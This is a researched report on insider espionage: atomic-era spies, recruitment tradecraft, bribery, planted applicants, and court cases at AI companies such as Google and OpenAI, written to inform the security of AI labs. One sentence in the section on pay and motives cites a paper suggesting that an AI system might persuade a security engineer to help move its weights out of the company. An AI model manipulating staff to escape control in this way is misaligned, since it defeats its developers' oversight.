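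Fuchs, Manning and Snowden all passed formal vetting, and Khan got a limited clearance, but better checks would not have helped equally in each case. More thorough vetting might have stopped Fuchs and Snowden, because there was already worrying information about them that the people deciding either discounted or never saw. It would probably not have stopped Manning. Officials said the Army's investigators didn't fault the decision to clear her, because they thought the trouble began in her personal life after she enlisted. Only continued attention from people around her could have caught that, and those who did pay attention had no power to act.

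None of the five started spying for money, so a company that looks only for debts and sudden wealth would have missed them all. Other spies did sell secrets for cash, and five famous cases can't show how common each motive is, but they do show that a well-paid employee can still decide that someone else ought to have the secret.

Compartmentalisation had mixed results. Groves kept most Manhattan Project workers ignorant of everything beyond their own task, so a typical factory worker could have revealed very little about the bomb. But the scientists at Los Alamos persuaded him to allow fairly open discussion there, because they thought it would help them solve problems faster. Fuchs and Hall had access to those discussions. The Soviets also had sources in other parts of the project, including one who supplied designs for the uranium works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and could combine what the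 different sources had learned.

Khan got past his restrictions because somebody needed a translator. Manning's network had few restrictions. Snowden's case is more encouraging, since even an administrator's powers didn't give him access to everything, so in March 2013 he took a different job that let him reach more documents. Internal barriers at least slowed him down, and a watchful employer might have questioned the move.

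### How far the comparison with AI holds

Physicists in several countries knew in advance that an atomic bomb could have enormous consequences, and Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, thinks their history may offer insights to people developing AI. In both fields, a fairly small number of experts understand the most valuable ideas, work best when they can talk freely, and are hard to replace. An AI company that badly needs a particular researcher faces the same temptation to overlook a warning about them that the Manhattan Project and Manning's unit faced.

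Los Alamos is most useful as a comparison for ideas that fit in a conversation. One well-placed person could give a competitor a great deal if progress in AI depends on a few such ideas, but less if it depends mostly on money, chips and scale. Even then, the 10,000 pages that went to Moscow suggest that a steady supply of routine engineering detail is valuable. Spies can't easily send a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying, so a rival has to hire the researcher to get it.

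The recipient also has to be able to use what it gets. Soviet scientists could check and apply the material quickly because Soviet physics was already strong. A capable AI laboratory that is slightly behind would probably gain more from a stolen method than a beginner.

A stolen idea can also weaken controls on physical goods. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore. The poorer ore left to the Soviets made a uranium bomb slow and expensive to build, but it was good enough for producing plutonium. The stolen implosion design gave them a way to use that plutonium in a bomb. Similarly, a stolen training method that needs less computing could partly make up for a shortage of chips.

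The Manning and Snowden cases are closer to the theft of weights, but the files they took differed from weights in two ways. First, they were smaller. A CD holds about 700 megabytes, so Manning would have needed nearly 3,000 discs to copy the 2-terabyte model from the previous section, though drives have since removed that obstacle. Second, secret documents are useful one at a time. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 of the documents Snowden took, less than a tenth of one percent, and that was enough to cause a worldwide controversy. Because a thousandth of a weights file is useless, a strict limit on how much anyone can remove protects weights much better than it would have protected the NSA's documents.

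The largest difference is that these states could investigate applicants' lives, make clearance a condition of work and threaten leakers with decades in prison. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953 for their part in atomic espionage. An AI company has none of these powers. It can dismiss or sue an employee and hope that prosecutors bring a trade secret case. With less to fear, people may be more willing to steal for money than the atomic spies were. They may also act out of conviction. Some AI researchers believe that powerful technology should be open to all, and Manning made a similar argument about information.

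States with all these powers still lost their secrets. Companies may well be doing worse, but famous failures can't prove it, because histories mostly cover spies who succeeded and were later exposed. They rarely mention an engineer who turned down a Soviet approach or a clerk whom a guard stopped at the gate. The known Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of the people who worked on the Manhattan Project, and nobody can say how many others would have spied if security had been weaker.

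Spies who were never discovered are also missing from these histories. In 1944, the Manhattan Project's historians wrote that prompt action had prevented any substantial leak of information. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports this claim from a newly declassified page of the official history. Yet the spies Fuchs and Hall were both at Los Alamos that year. George Koval, an American engineer trained by Soviet military intelligence before the US Army drafted him into the project, remained publicly unknown even longer than Hall. Most people first heard of him in 2007, when Russia gave him a posthumous medal.

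## Approaches from outside: conferences, job offers, planted applicants and payments

Many insiders are first approached by someone outside the organization, who may be an intelligence officer, a criminal or a competitor's recruiter. This person initially has no access to the secrets but can reach people who have it. Other insiders make the first contact themselves. Fuchs, Hall and Khan offered their services to a foreign government, and Manning and Snowden looked for people who would publish their files.

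### How a recruitment works

James Olson, a former chief of counterintelligence at the CIA, told a federal jury in Cincinnati in 2021 that all intelligence services recruit sources through the same step-by-step process, the "recruitment cycle". An officer spots someone with access, assesses what that person might respond to, builds a relationship around harmless requests, and then asks for something secret. If the person delivers, the officer tries to keep the source productive and quiet.

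Olson was testifying at the trial of Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who collected foreign aviation technology. The jury convicted Xu, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the verdict in *United States v. Xu* (2024). The opinion describes one attempted recruitment from the first message to the arrest.

Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, helped Xu with spotting. Xu gave him the names of at least nine people in America, and Ji sent back background reports on them, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. Assessment means finding out what a person lacks or resents. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who recruited Americans for Chinese intelligence, admitted in the Justice Department's *Statement of Offense* that his handlers had told him to ask whether targets were unhappy at work or short of money.

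In March 2017, a GE Aviation engineer who specialised in the composite fan blades of GE's jet engines received a LinkedIn message inviting him to lecture at a university in Nanjing. The university would pay for the trip, and he could combine it with a family visit. He replied that he couldn't share GE's proprietary information. But he didn't tell GE about the invitation, and before the trip he copied five of its training files to his personal computer without permission.

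After the lecture, his host gave him $3,500 for expenses and the talk. He also met Xu, who posed as "Qu Hui" from a provincial science association. Xu had now learned that he would come and take cash, though nobody had yet asked him to steal anything. Olson similarly said of one of Xu's later emails that the officer "wants to see how the target will respond to that request".

The FBI found out about the trip and interviewed the engineer that November. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. From then on Xu was dealing with the FBI, and his requests grew. In January 2018 he asked for information on system specifications and the design process, and received a two-page document that GE had agreed to release. In February he asked for a list of every file on the engineer's work computer. Next he wanted the engineer to bring the computer to a meeting in Europe and copy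 the files to a portable drive as well. Xu arrived in Belgium that April with $7,000 in envelopes, blank memory cards and an empty hard drive, and Belgian police arrested him.

Xu directed other sources, including Ji, but he never gained control of the engineer. A handler's control usually depends on what the source has already done. Someone who has taken cash for company files can't report the handler without also confessing, so fear can keep them working long after they stop caring about the money or flattery. Soviet officers paid even willing spies to gain this kind of control.

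Xu claimed that he had only wanted public information. The appeals court found plenty of evidence against this, including his false name, his warning not to use GE's email and his advice to meet where colleagues wouldn't see them. He received a 20-year prison sentence. The case is good evidence of how an intelligence officer works, because Xu made the requests himself, but much weaker evidence of how an employee reacts, since the engineer spent the last five months following the FBI's instructions.

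### Conferences, dinners and laptops

The same approach would work well on AI researchers. They travel to conferences, give invited talks and meet possible employers over dinner, and it is normal for a university to offer to pay for their flights. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, quotes Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, who says that an approach may begin at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app, and rarely begins with a request for secrets. His warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive work and encouragement to keep things secret.

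Outsiders can sometimes obtain research secrets through conversation alone. The FBI has long warned businesses about elicitation techniques such as flattery, pretended ignorance and deliberate mistakes that invite correction. For example, a stranger at a poster session might remark that a certain training method obviously can't work on large models. A researcher whose company uses it every day may reply that it works fine with one small change. That reply could save a competitor weeks of work, and the researcher may not realize they disclosed anything sensitive.

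Nobody knows how often this happens to AI companies. Careless talk isn't a crime, so it rarely reaches a court, and the person who talked may not realise there is anything to report. Court records therefore make recruitment look more important than elicitation, which may be wrong.

Intelligence services have used seduction to recruit insiders. In the 1980s Clayton Lonetree, a US Marine guarding the embassy in Moscow, began an affair with a Soviet woman who worked there. She introduced him to a KGB officer who posed as her uncle, and a court-martial convicted Lonetree of espionage in 1987. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that firms including OpenAI now train staff to recognise "honeypots", people who start a romance to collect intelligence.

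A traveller's computer is also at risk, even if its owner would never agree to spy. While Xu's colleagues took visiting experts to dinner, others hacked or copied the computers the experts had left in their hotel rooms, according to the Justice Department. In 2013 Xu also had an insider at a French engine maker's site in China put malicious software on a visiting French employee's work computer, to get into the company's network in France once the visitor went home.

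US counterintelligence officials advise business travellers to leave behind any device or data they don't need, to assume that hotel rooms may be searched, and to have devices checked after the trip. New Zealand publishes separate guides on travelling abroad for business and on hosting foreign delegations (listed in Waikato Chamber of Commerce, 2025). Hosting deserves its own guide because visitors on a tour may see screens and whiteboards that a hacker can't.

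A nearly empty loan laptop is a good defence against a search during dinner. An AI researcher's loan laptop should also have no saved logins, since access to the company's servers may be more valuable than any file on it. But a loan laptop wouldn't have stopped the GE engineer, who used his own computer. A rule that staff report paid invitations might have stopped him, if he had followed it, because GE could have asked questions before he flew. Such a rule probably works best if the company approves most trips quickly, since researchers who expect a refusal have a reason not to report invitations.

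### Job adverts and false consultancies

Recruiters can also wait for targets to approach them. In 2018 Yeo set up a fake consulting company with the same name as a well-known American one and advertised jobs. According to The Washington Times (2020), about 400 people sent résumés. The Justice Department says nine in ten came from US military and government staff with security clearances. Yeo paid some of his contacts to write reports, supposedly for clients in Asia. The reports went to Chinese intelligence, which had told him at one meeting to get non-public information on artificial intelligence and other subjects. He pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal foreign agent and was sentenced to 14 months in prison.

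In June 2026, the security agencies of the "Five Eyes" (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned that Chinese military intelligence was using the same method on a large scale, and The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* mentions thousands of adverts. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* describes the stages. Recruiters post adverts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, and rank the résumés by likely access to sensitive information. They interview candidates by video without revealing who they are, and commission a trial report on a topic such as international trade. Then the "client" wants more privileged material, and the conversation moves to an encrypted app. Candidates are paid between a few hundred and several thousand dollars for each report, often from the account of someone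 they have never met.

The trial report serves much the same purpose as the lecture in Nanjing. Writing about trade policy for money is legal and gets the candidate used to delivering on request. New Zealand's security service (NZSIS) says in its *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* that by the time people realise something is wrong, they have often shared information they otherwise wouldn't have. Canada adds that recruiters may never reveal who they work for, so that their sources can deny having known.

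Beijing has repeatedly rejected such claims as "pure fabrication and malicious slander", according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026). The bulletin contains little that outsiders could check and no count of cases. But Yeo admitted in court to almost exactly this method, so the general description is credible even if the scale is uncertain.

The warning is mainly for government and military staff, though Canada says foreign services also target people in private companies and universities. An AI engineer might find a false consultancy even harder to recognise than a soldier would, because genuine "expert networks" pay people in many industries by the hour to explain their field to investors over the phone. An offer of several hundred dollars to discuss trends in AI training could come from an investment fund, a competitor or a foreign service,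 and the first call might sound the same in each case. A company can avoid having to tell such offers apart by banning paid consulting about its own field.

### Talent programmes and ordinary hiring

Many countries try to attract scientists, and some governments recruit them openly. The best-known scheme is China's Thousand Talents Plan, started in 2008, which offered researchers abroad money and laboratories to work in China full time or part time. Joining such a programme isn't theft, but US officials worry that part-time members may hide one employer from the other.

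Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, had a contract under China's Thousand Talents plan that promised up to $50,000 a month. A jury convicted him in 2021 of lying to the government about it and of tax offences, but prosecutors never accused him of stealing secrets. Xiaorong You, a chemical engineer, stole her employers' formulas for the coatings inside drink cans, planned to make the coatings in China and applied for Thousand Talents money to help pay for it. The Sixth Circuit (2023) upheld her convictions, rejecting her argument that racist testimony had made the trial unfair, but ordered a new sentencing hearing.

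A programme that rewards applicants for bringing valuable technology can encourage theft without asking for it. US law can still treat such theft as espionage. Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at GE's power division who had businesses in China, argued that prosecutors had to show that a foreign government had sponsored or coordinated his actions. In *United States v. Zheng* (2024), the Second Circuit upheld his conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-GE Engineer’s Economic Espionage Conviction Withstands Appeal* (2024) explains that the law doesn't require proof that a government directed the theft. Zheng was sentenced to 24 months, a tenth of Xu's sentence.

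Competitors are by far the most common outside recruiters, and nearly everything they do is legal. An AI company may hire a rival's researcher, double their pay and put them on the same kind of problem. In California, where several leading AI companies are based, courts won't enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Federal trade secret law allows a judge to forbid someone to use a particular secret, but not to keep them out of a job merely because of what they know.

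Researchers who change jobs may take their general skill and experience with them, but not trade secrets, whether memorized or stored on a drive. Hiring becomes theft when the employee copies files before leaving, or when the new employer asks for a specific secret or knowingly uses one. For example, a recruiter can ask a candidate to describe the problems they have solved, but not the exact data mixture used to train their old employer's latest model, because that would be a secret.

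That line is clear enough for files but much harder to draw for what a researcher remembers, such as which twenty experiments failed. That knowledge could save the new employer a lot of money, and the researcher can't choose to forget it. They can use it just by suggesting better experiments, and it's hard to prove where the suggestions came from. A company that hires half of a rival's team may get most of what a spy could have stolen. Good pay and working conditions are probably a better defence against this than the law.

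### Planted applicants

An outsider who can't recruit an employee may try to become one. North Korea has done this more often than anyone else on the public record, mostly through remote IT jobs. A worker overseas applies under a stolen American identity. The company then ships the new employee's laptop to a "laptop farm", a home or office in the United States where an accomplice keeps the machines running. The accomplice sets up remote access, as Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) describes, and the worker logs in from abroad while appearing to be in the country.

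Prosecutions of the accomplices give some idea of the scale.

| Accomplice | Role | US companies | Money | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | Ran a laptop farm at home in Arizona | 309 | About $17 million generated | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | Ran laptop farms | More than 100 | More than $5 million generated | 108 and 92 months |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Sold stolen identities | 40 | More than $1.4 million forfeited | 60 months |

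The Wangs' scheme used at least 80 stolen identities, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Chapman charged the North Koreans $176,850 for her help, Fortune (2025) reports. In May 2026 the Justice Department announced the seventh and eighth sentences of laptop farmers in five months. The company counts may overlap, so adding them wouldn't give a reliable total.

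Most of these workers seem to have wanted the salary. The Chapman and Wang schemes brought in around $50,000 per company, which looks like part of a year's ordinary wages. US officials say the money supports North Korea's weapons programmes. But an employee who came for the wages can still take secrets. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges alleging that one worker had accessed files, including export-controlled technical data, at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The FBI also warned that year that North Korean workers had copied companies' code and threatened to publish it unless the companies paid.

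AI companies are targets too. Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Anthropic didn't say in the filing how many there were or whether any were hired. Companies can guard against such applicants by, for example, checking identity documents in person and requiring new staff to collect their laptops at the office. A leading AI company that keeps its most sensitive work on site is better protected still, because someone working remotely through a laptop farm can't do that work.

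Someone who applies under their own name is much harder to catch. Ji, the student who wrote background reports for Xu, joined the US Army in 2016 through a programme for foreigners with needed skills. He told his handlers that he had infiltrated the military, and he planned to become a citizen and get a top-secret clearance. His name and language skills were genuine, so an identity check would have found nothing. An identity check would also miss a talented machine learning graduate who had promised to help a government. Employers can't search intelligence files for evidence of such a promise themselves, so they would need a government to do it for them.

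Planting an applicant is slow, because the person has to pass the interviews and may then wait years for useful access. A state can wait that long, and it doesn't have to aim for the research team. Cleaning, maintenance and data-centre jobs have easier interviews and may bring someone physically closer to the machines.

### What insiders have been offered

Known payments to insiders range from a few hundred dollars to a few million.

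| Target | Who paid or offered | Sum | In return for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames, CIA officer, 1985–1994 | Soviet, then Russian intelligence | About $2.5 million paid | Names of CIA sources and other secrets |
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter manager, 2014–2015 | A Saudi official | At least $200,000, plus a watch he advertised for $42,000 | Information about users |
| GE Aviation engineer, 2017–2018 | Xu | $3,500 paid; Xu brought $7,000 more to Belgium | A lecture, then design files |
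| Tesla employee, 2020 | A Russian working with criminals | $1 million offered | Installing malicious software |
| US phone company staff, 2021 | A member of the hacking group Lapsus$ | Up to $20,000 a week advertised | "Inside jobs" |
| Coinbase support agents, disclosed in 2025 | Criminals | $200 per photographed record, according to a lawsuit | Customer data |
| CrowdStrike employee, 2025 | Criminals | $25,000, according to the hackers | Pictures of internal screens |

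Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer in debt from a divorce, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985. The information he gave the Soviets led to the deaths of at least ten people. On a government salary, he bought a $540,000 house in cash and drove a Jaguar to work, but the CIA took years to look seriously at where the money came from.

Two Twitter employees whose jobs gave them access to user data were accused of working for Saudi Arabia. A jury convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022. The other, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, allegedly looked up more than 6,000 accounts, including those of Saudi dissidents. He left for Saudi Arabia in 2015, so no court has tested the accusation against him.

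At Tesla, the visitor took the employee and some friends on a trip to Lake Tahoe before making his offer. The plan was to steal data and threaten to publish it. The employee told Tesla, which called the FBI. The employee then recorded further meetings. This is the most encouraging case in the table because one person stopped the plan by reporting an offer, before any damage was done. Most of the other cases were discovered after some damage.

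The criminals who attacked Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, targeted people who earn much less than AI researchers. They bribed outsourced support agents outside the United States, for whom $200 per photograph of customer data was probably a lot of money. They obtained data on nearly 70,000 customers and used it to impersonate Coinbase and trick people into handing over money. Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom and estimated that the attack would cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

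The criminal group Lapsus$ advertised publicly for insiders at phone, software and gaming companies, among others. Microsoft, itself a victim, found that the group had paid its targets' employees and suppliers for login details. Advertising saves criminals the work of finding and assessing recruits, because anyone who answers is already interested, and it spares disgruntled employees the risk of looking for a buyer.

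The sums are small compared with the potential losses. Xu's trial judge put the intended loss to GE at about $50 million, assuming that a Chinese competitor would take just 1% of GE's engine business for a year. Xu had paid or brought $10,500, about 0.02% of that. His full costs were higher, since his ministry also paid for officers, travel and other attempts that failed.

These prices are weak evidence of what it would cost to buy a frontier model's weights, because the table includes only cases that became public. RAND's scale of attackers is a better guide to what a state could pay. It gives a standard operation by a leading state agency a budget of up to $10 million. That is four times what Ames received in nine years, though it also has to cover the operation's other costs.

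### Does high pay protect AI companies?

A bribe that would change a support agent's life may be worth only a year's pay to a leading AI researcher. The researcher also has more to lose. Someone with a $1 million salary and company shares would risk both, plus up to 15 years in prison, by accepting a $1 million bribe. High pay probably prevents most criminals, and many casual approaches, from succeeding with top staff.

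But many people with access, such as contractors, data-centre technicians and suppliers' support staff, earn much less than that, and an attacker can bribe the cheapest person who can reach the target. High salaries for researchers don't prevent this, so the company has to limit what lower-paid staff can reach or make sure that its suppliers pay and supervise them properly.

Employees with large salaries can also have money problems. Their shares in a private company may be worth millions on paper but impossible to sell when a gambling debt is due. An expensive house and a divorce can put someone with a high income in the same position as Ames.

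Ideology and grievance depend much less on pay. None of the five insiders from the atomic programmes and the leaked American files started for money, and Ana Montes, a US defence analyst who spied for Cuba from 1985 to 2001, took almost none. An AI researcher might feel that their own country deserves to catch up. Someone earning $1 million a year can resent a lost promotion or a cancelled project just as much as someone earning less. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, argue that an AI system might one day persuade an insider, such as a security engineer, to help move its weights out of the company.

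Good pay protects least against coercion, because a government can threaten an employee's parents instead of offering money. Anthropic warns in its filing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join, according to Constantin. People with relatives in an authoritarian country are the most exposed, and Xu generally chose targets with connections to China. This exposure is a good reason to offer such employees help and a safe way to report threats, rather than to distrust them. An employee who expects suspicion may be afraid to report the first approach, when the company could still help.

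High pay is therefore a useful defence against one motive in one group of employees. It may also give managers a false sense of security if they assume that nobody so well paid would steal.

### Executives as targets

Intelligence services can also reach a company's secrets through an executive's personal relationships. They may recruit someone already close to the executive or direct someone to start a relationship. An employee of a customer or supplier has ordinary business reasons to meet the executive, so the contact may not look suspicious.

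China has denied any espionage. Huang told Congress he didn't believe he had ever given her sensitive or confidential information and hadn't thought she was a spy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). He also said the government had never given him a "defensive briefing", a warning to someone a foreign service may be targeting. Nvidia's board doesn't think the affair compromised company secrets or national security.

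The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that President Trump, who had called for the reinstatement, said the government knew of no evidence that Huang had broken the law, and that the attorney general had confirmed this. Congressional investigations continue. Senators at a hearing on 3 December were at least as interested in whether Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang acknowledged there for the first time that smuggling had taken place, while Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

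No public evidence shows that any secret was passed on. But if the officials' suspicions are right, a foreign intelligence service had a source in a close relationship with the head of the most important company in its field. An executive may not be able to open a weights file, but knows the company's plans, can introduce a friend to other important people and can overrule staff who object. The Justice Department claims that an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder was in contact with a Saudi royal, which suggests that powerful people may also be behind such approaches.

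Executives are also hard to protect because the people responsible for security work for them. O'Neill told Fortune that by the time someone raises a concern, the executive "may already be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen". A junior employee who ignores such a warning can lose access the same day. A warning to a chief executive probably has to come from someone on the board or in government who is willing to deliver it.

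## Court cases and leaks at AI companies

The best-documented theft from an AI company is Linwei Ding's, because a jury heard evidence for 11 days and the judge then spent months deciding what that evidence had proved. Most other accusations against insiders rest on a complaint or an indictment, which gives only the accuser's side. Two models, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral, leaked after their developers had shared them with outsiders.

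### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the material he took into seven categories of trade secret, covering Google's own AI chips, the systems that connect chips bought from another company, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, and a custom networking card. None of the categories covers model weights, but a competitor would have learned how to build and run the kind of data centre in which Google trains its models.

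For nearly a year from 21 May 2022, Ding copied text from internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's cloud service.

Sources differ on how much Ding stole. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* mentions more than 2,000 pages, while Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. The two page counts probably cover different sets of documents. Only 105 documents were at issue in the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, so the lower count may refer to those and the higher one to everything Ding copied. Even 14,000 pages would be only about 42 megabytes as plain text, far too little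 for a cap on network traffic to stop.

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing AI data centres. He sent its members a document saying they had experience with Google's platform and just needed to "replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

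### How Google found out

Google had guards, cameras and badge readers, and it limited access to the most sensitive documents by job. It also logged file transfers out of its network, so it had a record of Ding's uploads all along, but nobody acted on it.

On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator on 8 December that he had uploaded them as evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. Google had him sign a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

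Google searched Ding's older activity only after learning, around 29 December, that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing the month before. It then found the year of uploads, along with camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at work.

If Google had searched the same logs on 8 December, it would probably have found the earlier uploads three weeks sooner. The delay mattered because Ding downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and so after signing the statement. An employee caught with some files may well have taken others, so checking is safer than relying on a signed denial.

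### Why the judge threw out the espionage convictions

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on 14 counts, one of trade secret theft and one of economic espionage for each category of secret. His lawyers had argued that nothing showed he meant to use the documents. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that one lawyer told the jury Ding had "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did".

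Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). That intent is enough for trade secret theft but not for economic espionage, which must involve a foreign government.

Prosecutors' evidence linking Ding to the Chinese government included Zhisuan's plan to offer its services to government agencies and universities, Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme, and his investor presentations, which cited Beijing's AI policies. In an earlier order, Chhabria had accepted that a plan to serve government bodies directly could satisfy the law, Courthouse News reports. He was more sceptical that Ding wanted to help China by advancing its AI industry, since Ding might simply have seen an opportunity for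 himself.

After the trial, the main problem was that prosecutors had told the jury Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence of plans involving the state dated from September 2023 onwards. At a hearing in June, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to conclude that Ding already had those plans in the spring. One prosecutor replied that a jury could reasonably believe Ding had them from the start. Another argued that the download in December was part of the same continuing crime, which would have made the autumn evidence relevant. Chhabria thought that the crime was complete by April and that prosecutors had never told the jury the download was itself a theft.

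On 20 August Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. In a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that there was no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to an official. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown point out in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) that a defendant's ineptitude can make it harder to prove the intent required for espionage.

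The appeals court that ruled against Zheng, the GE engineer, held that prosecutors don't have to show that a government sponsored the theft. Chhabria's ruling is compatible with that decision, because prosecutors still have to show what the thief intended or knew. By his reasoning, an employee who copies files for a start-up and only later thinks of selling to a state hasn't committed espionage by copying them. Prosecutors could separately charge an employee who then passed the files to that state, but they had no evidence that Ding had done so.

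### A sentence of less than a year

Ding faced up to ten years in prison on each theft count. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The prison term may be a day short of a year because of immigration law. Ding is a Chinese national, and a theft sentence of a year or more can count as an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation very hard to avoid.

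Reports differ on the fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500 and attributes the figure to the judge. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), which draws on Reuters, gives $25,000. One figure presumably has a zero added or dropped, and the attribution to the judge is only a slight reason to prefer the lower one. Both are small compared with the restitution and the maximum of $250,000 per count.

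Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. They argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors couldn't show he intended to cause any, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Federal sentencing guidelines tie the recommended prison term for theft largely to the loss the thief caused or intended. Google still has its designs, and nobody showed that a competitor had used them. A thief who is caught early may therefore get a lighter sentence than one who is caught after the company has lost money.

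Ding's sentence is fairly close to the one in the well-known earlier case of Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google's self-driving car project and later joined Uber. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts of trade secret theft. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison, fined $95,000 and ordered to pay about $756,000 in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the prison term. An engineer considering taking files to a start-up might reasonably expect a year or two in prison if caught, rather than the ten-year maximum. That may do little to deter someone who hopes to build a valuable company.

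The US State Department later sanctioned Ding's business partners without a trial, on 19 October. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them: Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, which invests in start-ups; and three funds or partnerships connected with MiraclePlus. A MiraclePlus affiliate had agreed to invest in Zhisuan for a 7% stake. The sanctions law covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, even without a link to a foreign government. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

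### The recorder at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder behind the television in an executive meeting room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into one of the television's USB ports. The company concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

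Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and previously at Meta, of spying on OpenAI, according to Combs in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Before OpenAI found a hidden recorder in a room on 30 September, security cameras had filmed him near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there. The complaint calls the device "Recording Device 1", which implies a second. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says that footage from 5 October shows Alfozan planting a hidden recorder. If so, he planted it five days after OpenAI had found the first one, while the company was presumably watching the room.

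The allegations also include searches that Alfozan made with an internal AI tool. Because such tools can search a company's documents, they could be very useful to an insider who doesn't know where the secrets are, but they can also record every question the insider asks.

The Hindi newspaper Jagran reports that Alfozan is accused of secretly recording dozens of meetings. That would be a lot for one room in two days, so if the allegation is right, the recording probably began earlier or also took place elsewhere. OpenAI's quick discovery of one device would then be less reassuring than it looks.

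OpenAI called the recorder "sophisticated", while press reports describe a circuit board that costs about $14. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a thumb-sized board with a microphone. Both descriptions could be fair, since cheap parts can make a small recorder that encrypts its recordings and draws power from a television. The price is also little evidence of who was behind it, since an amateur would buy cheap parts and an intelligence service might prefer parts that anyone could have bought. The device was dangerous because of its position, which depended on someone having access to the room.

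### Saudi contacts and a narrow charge

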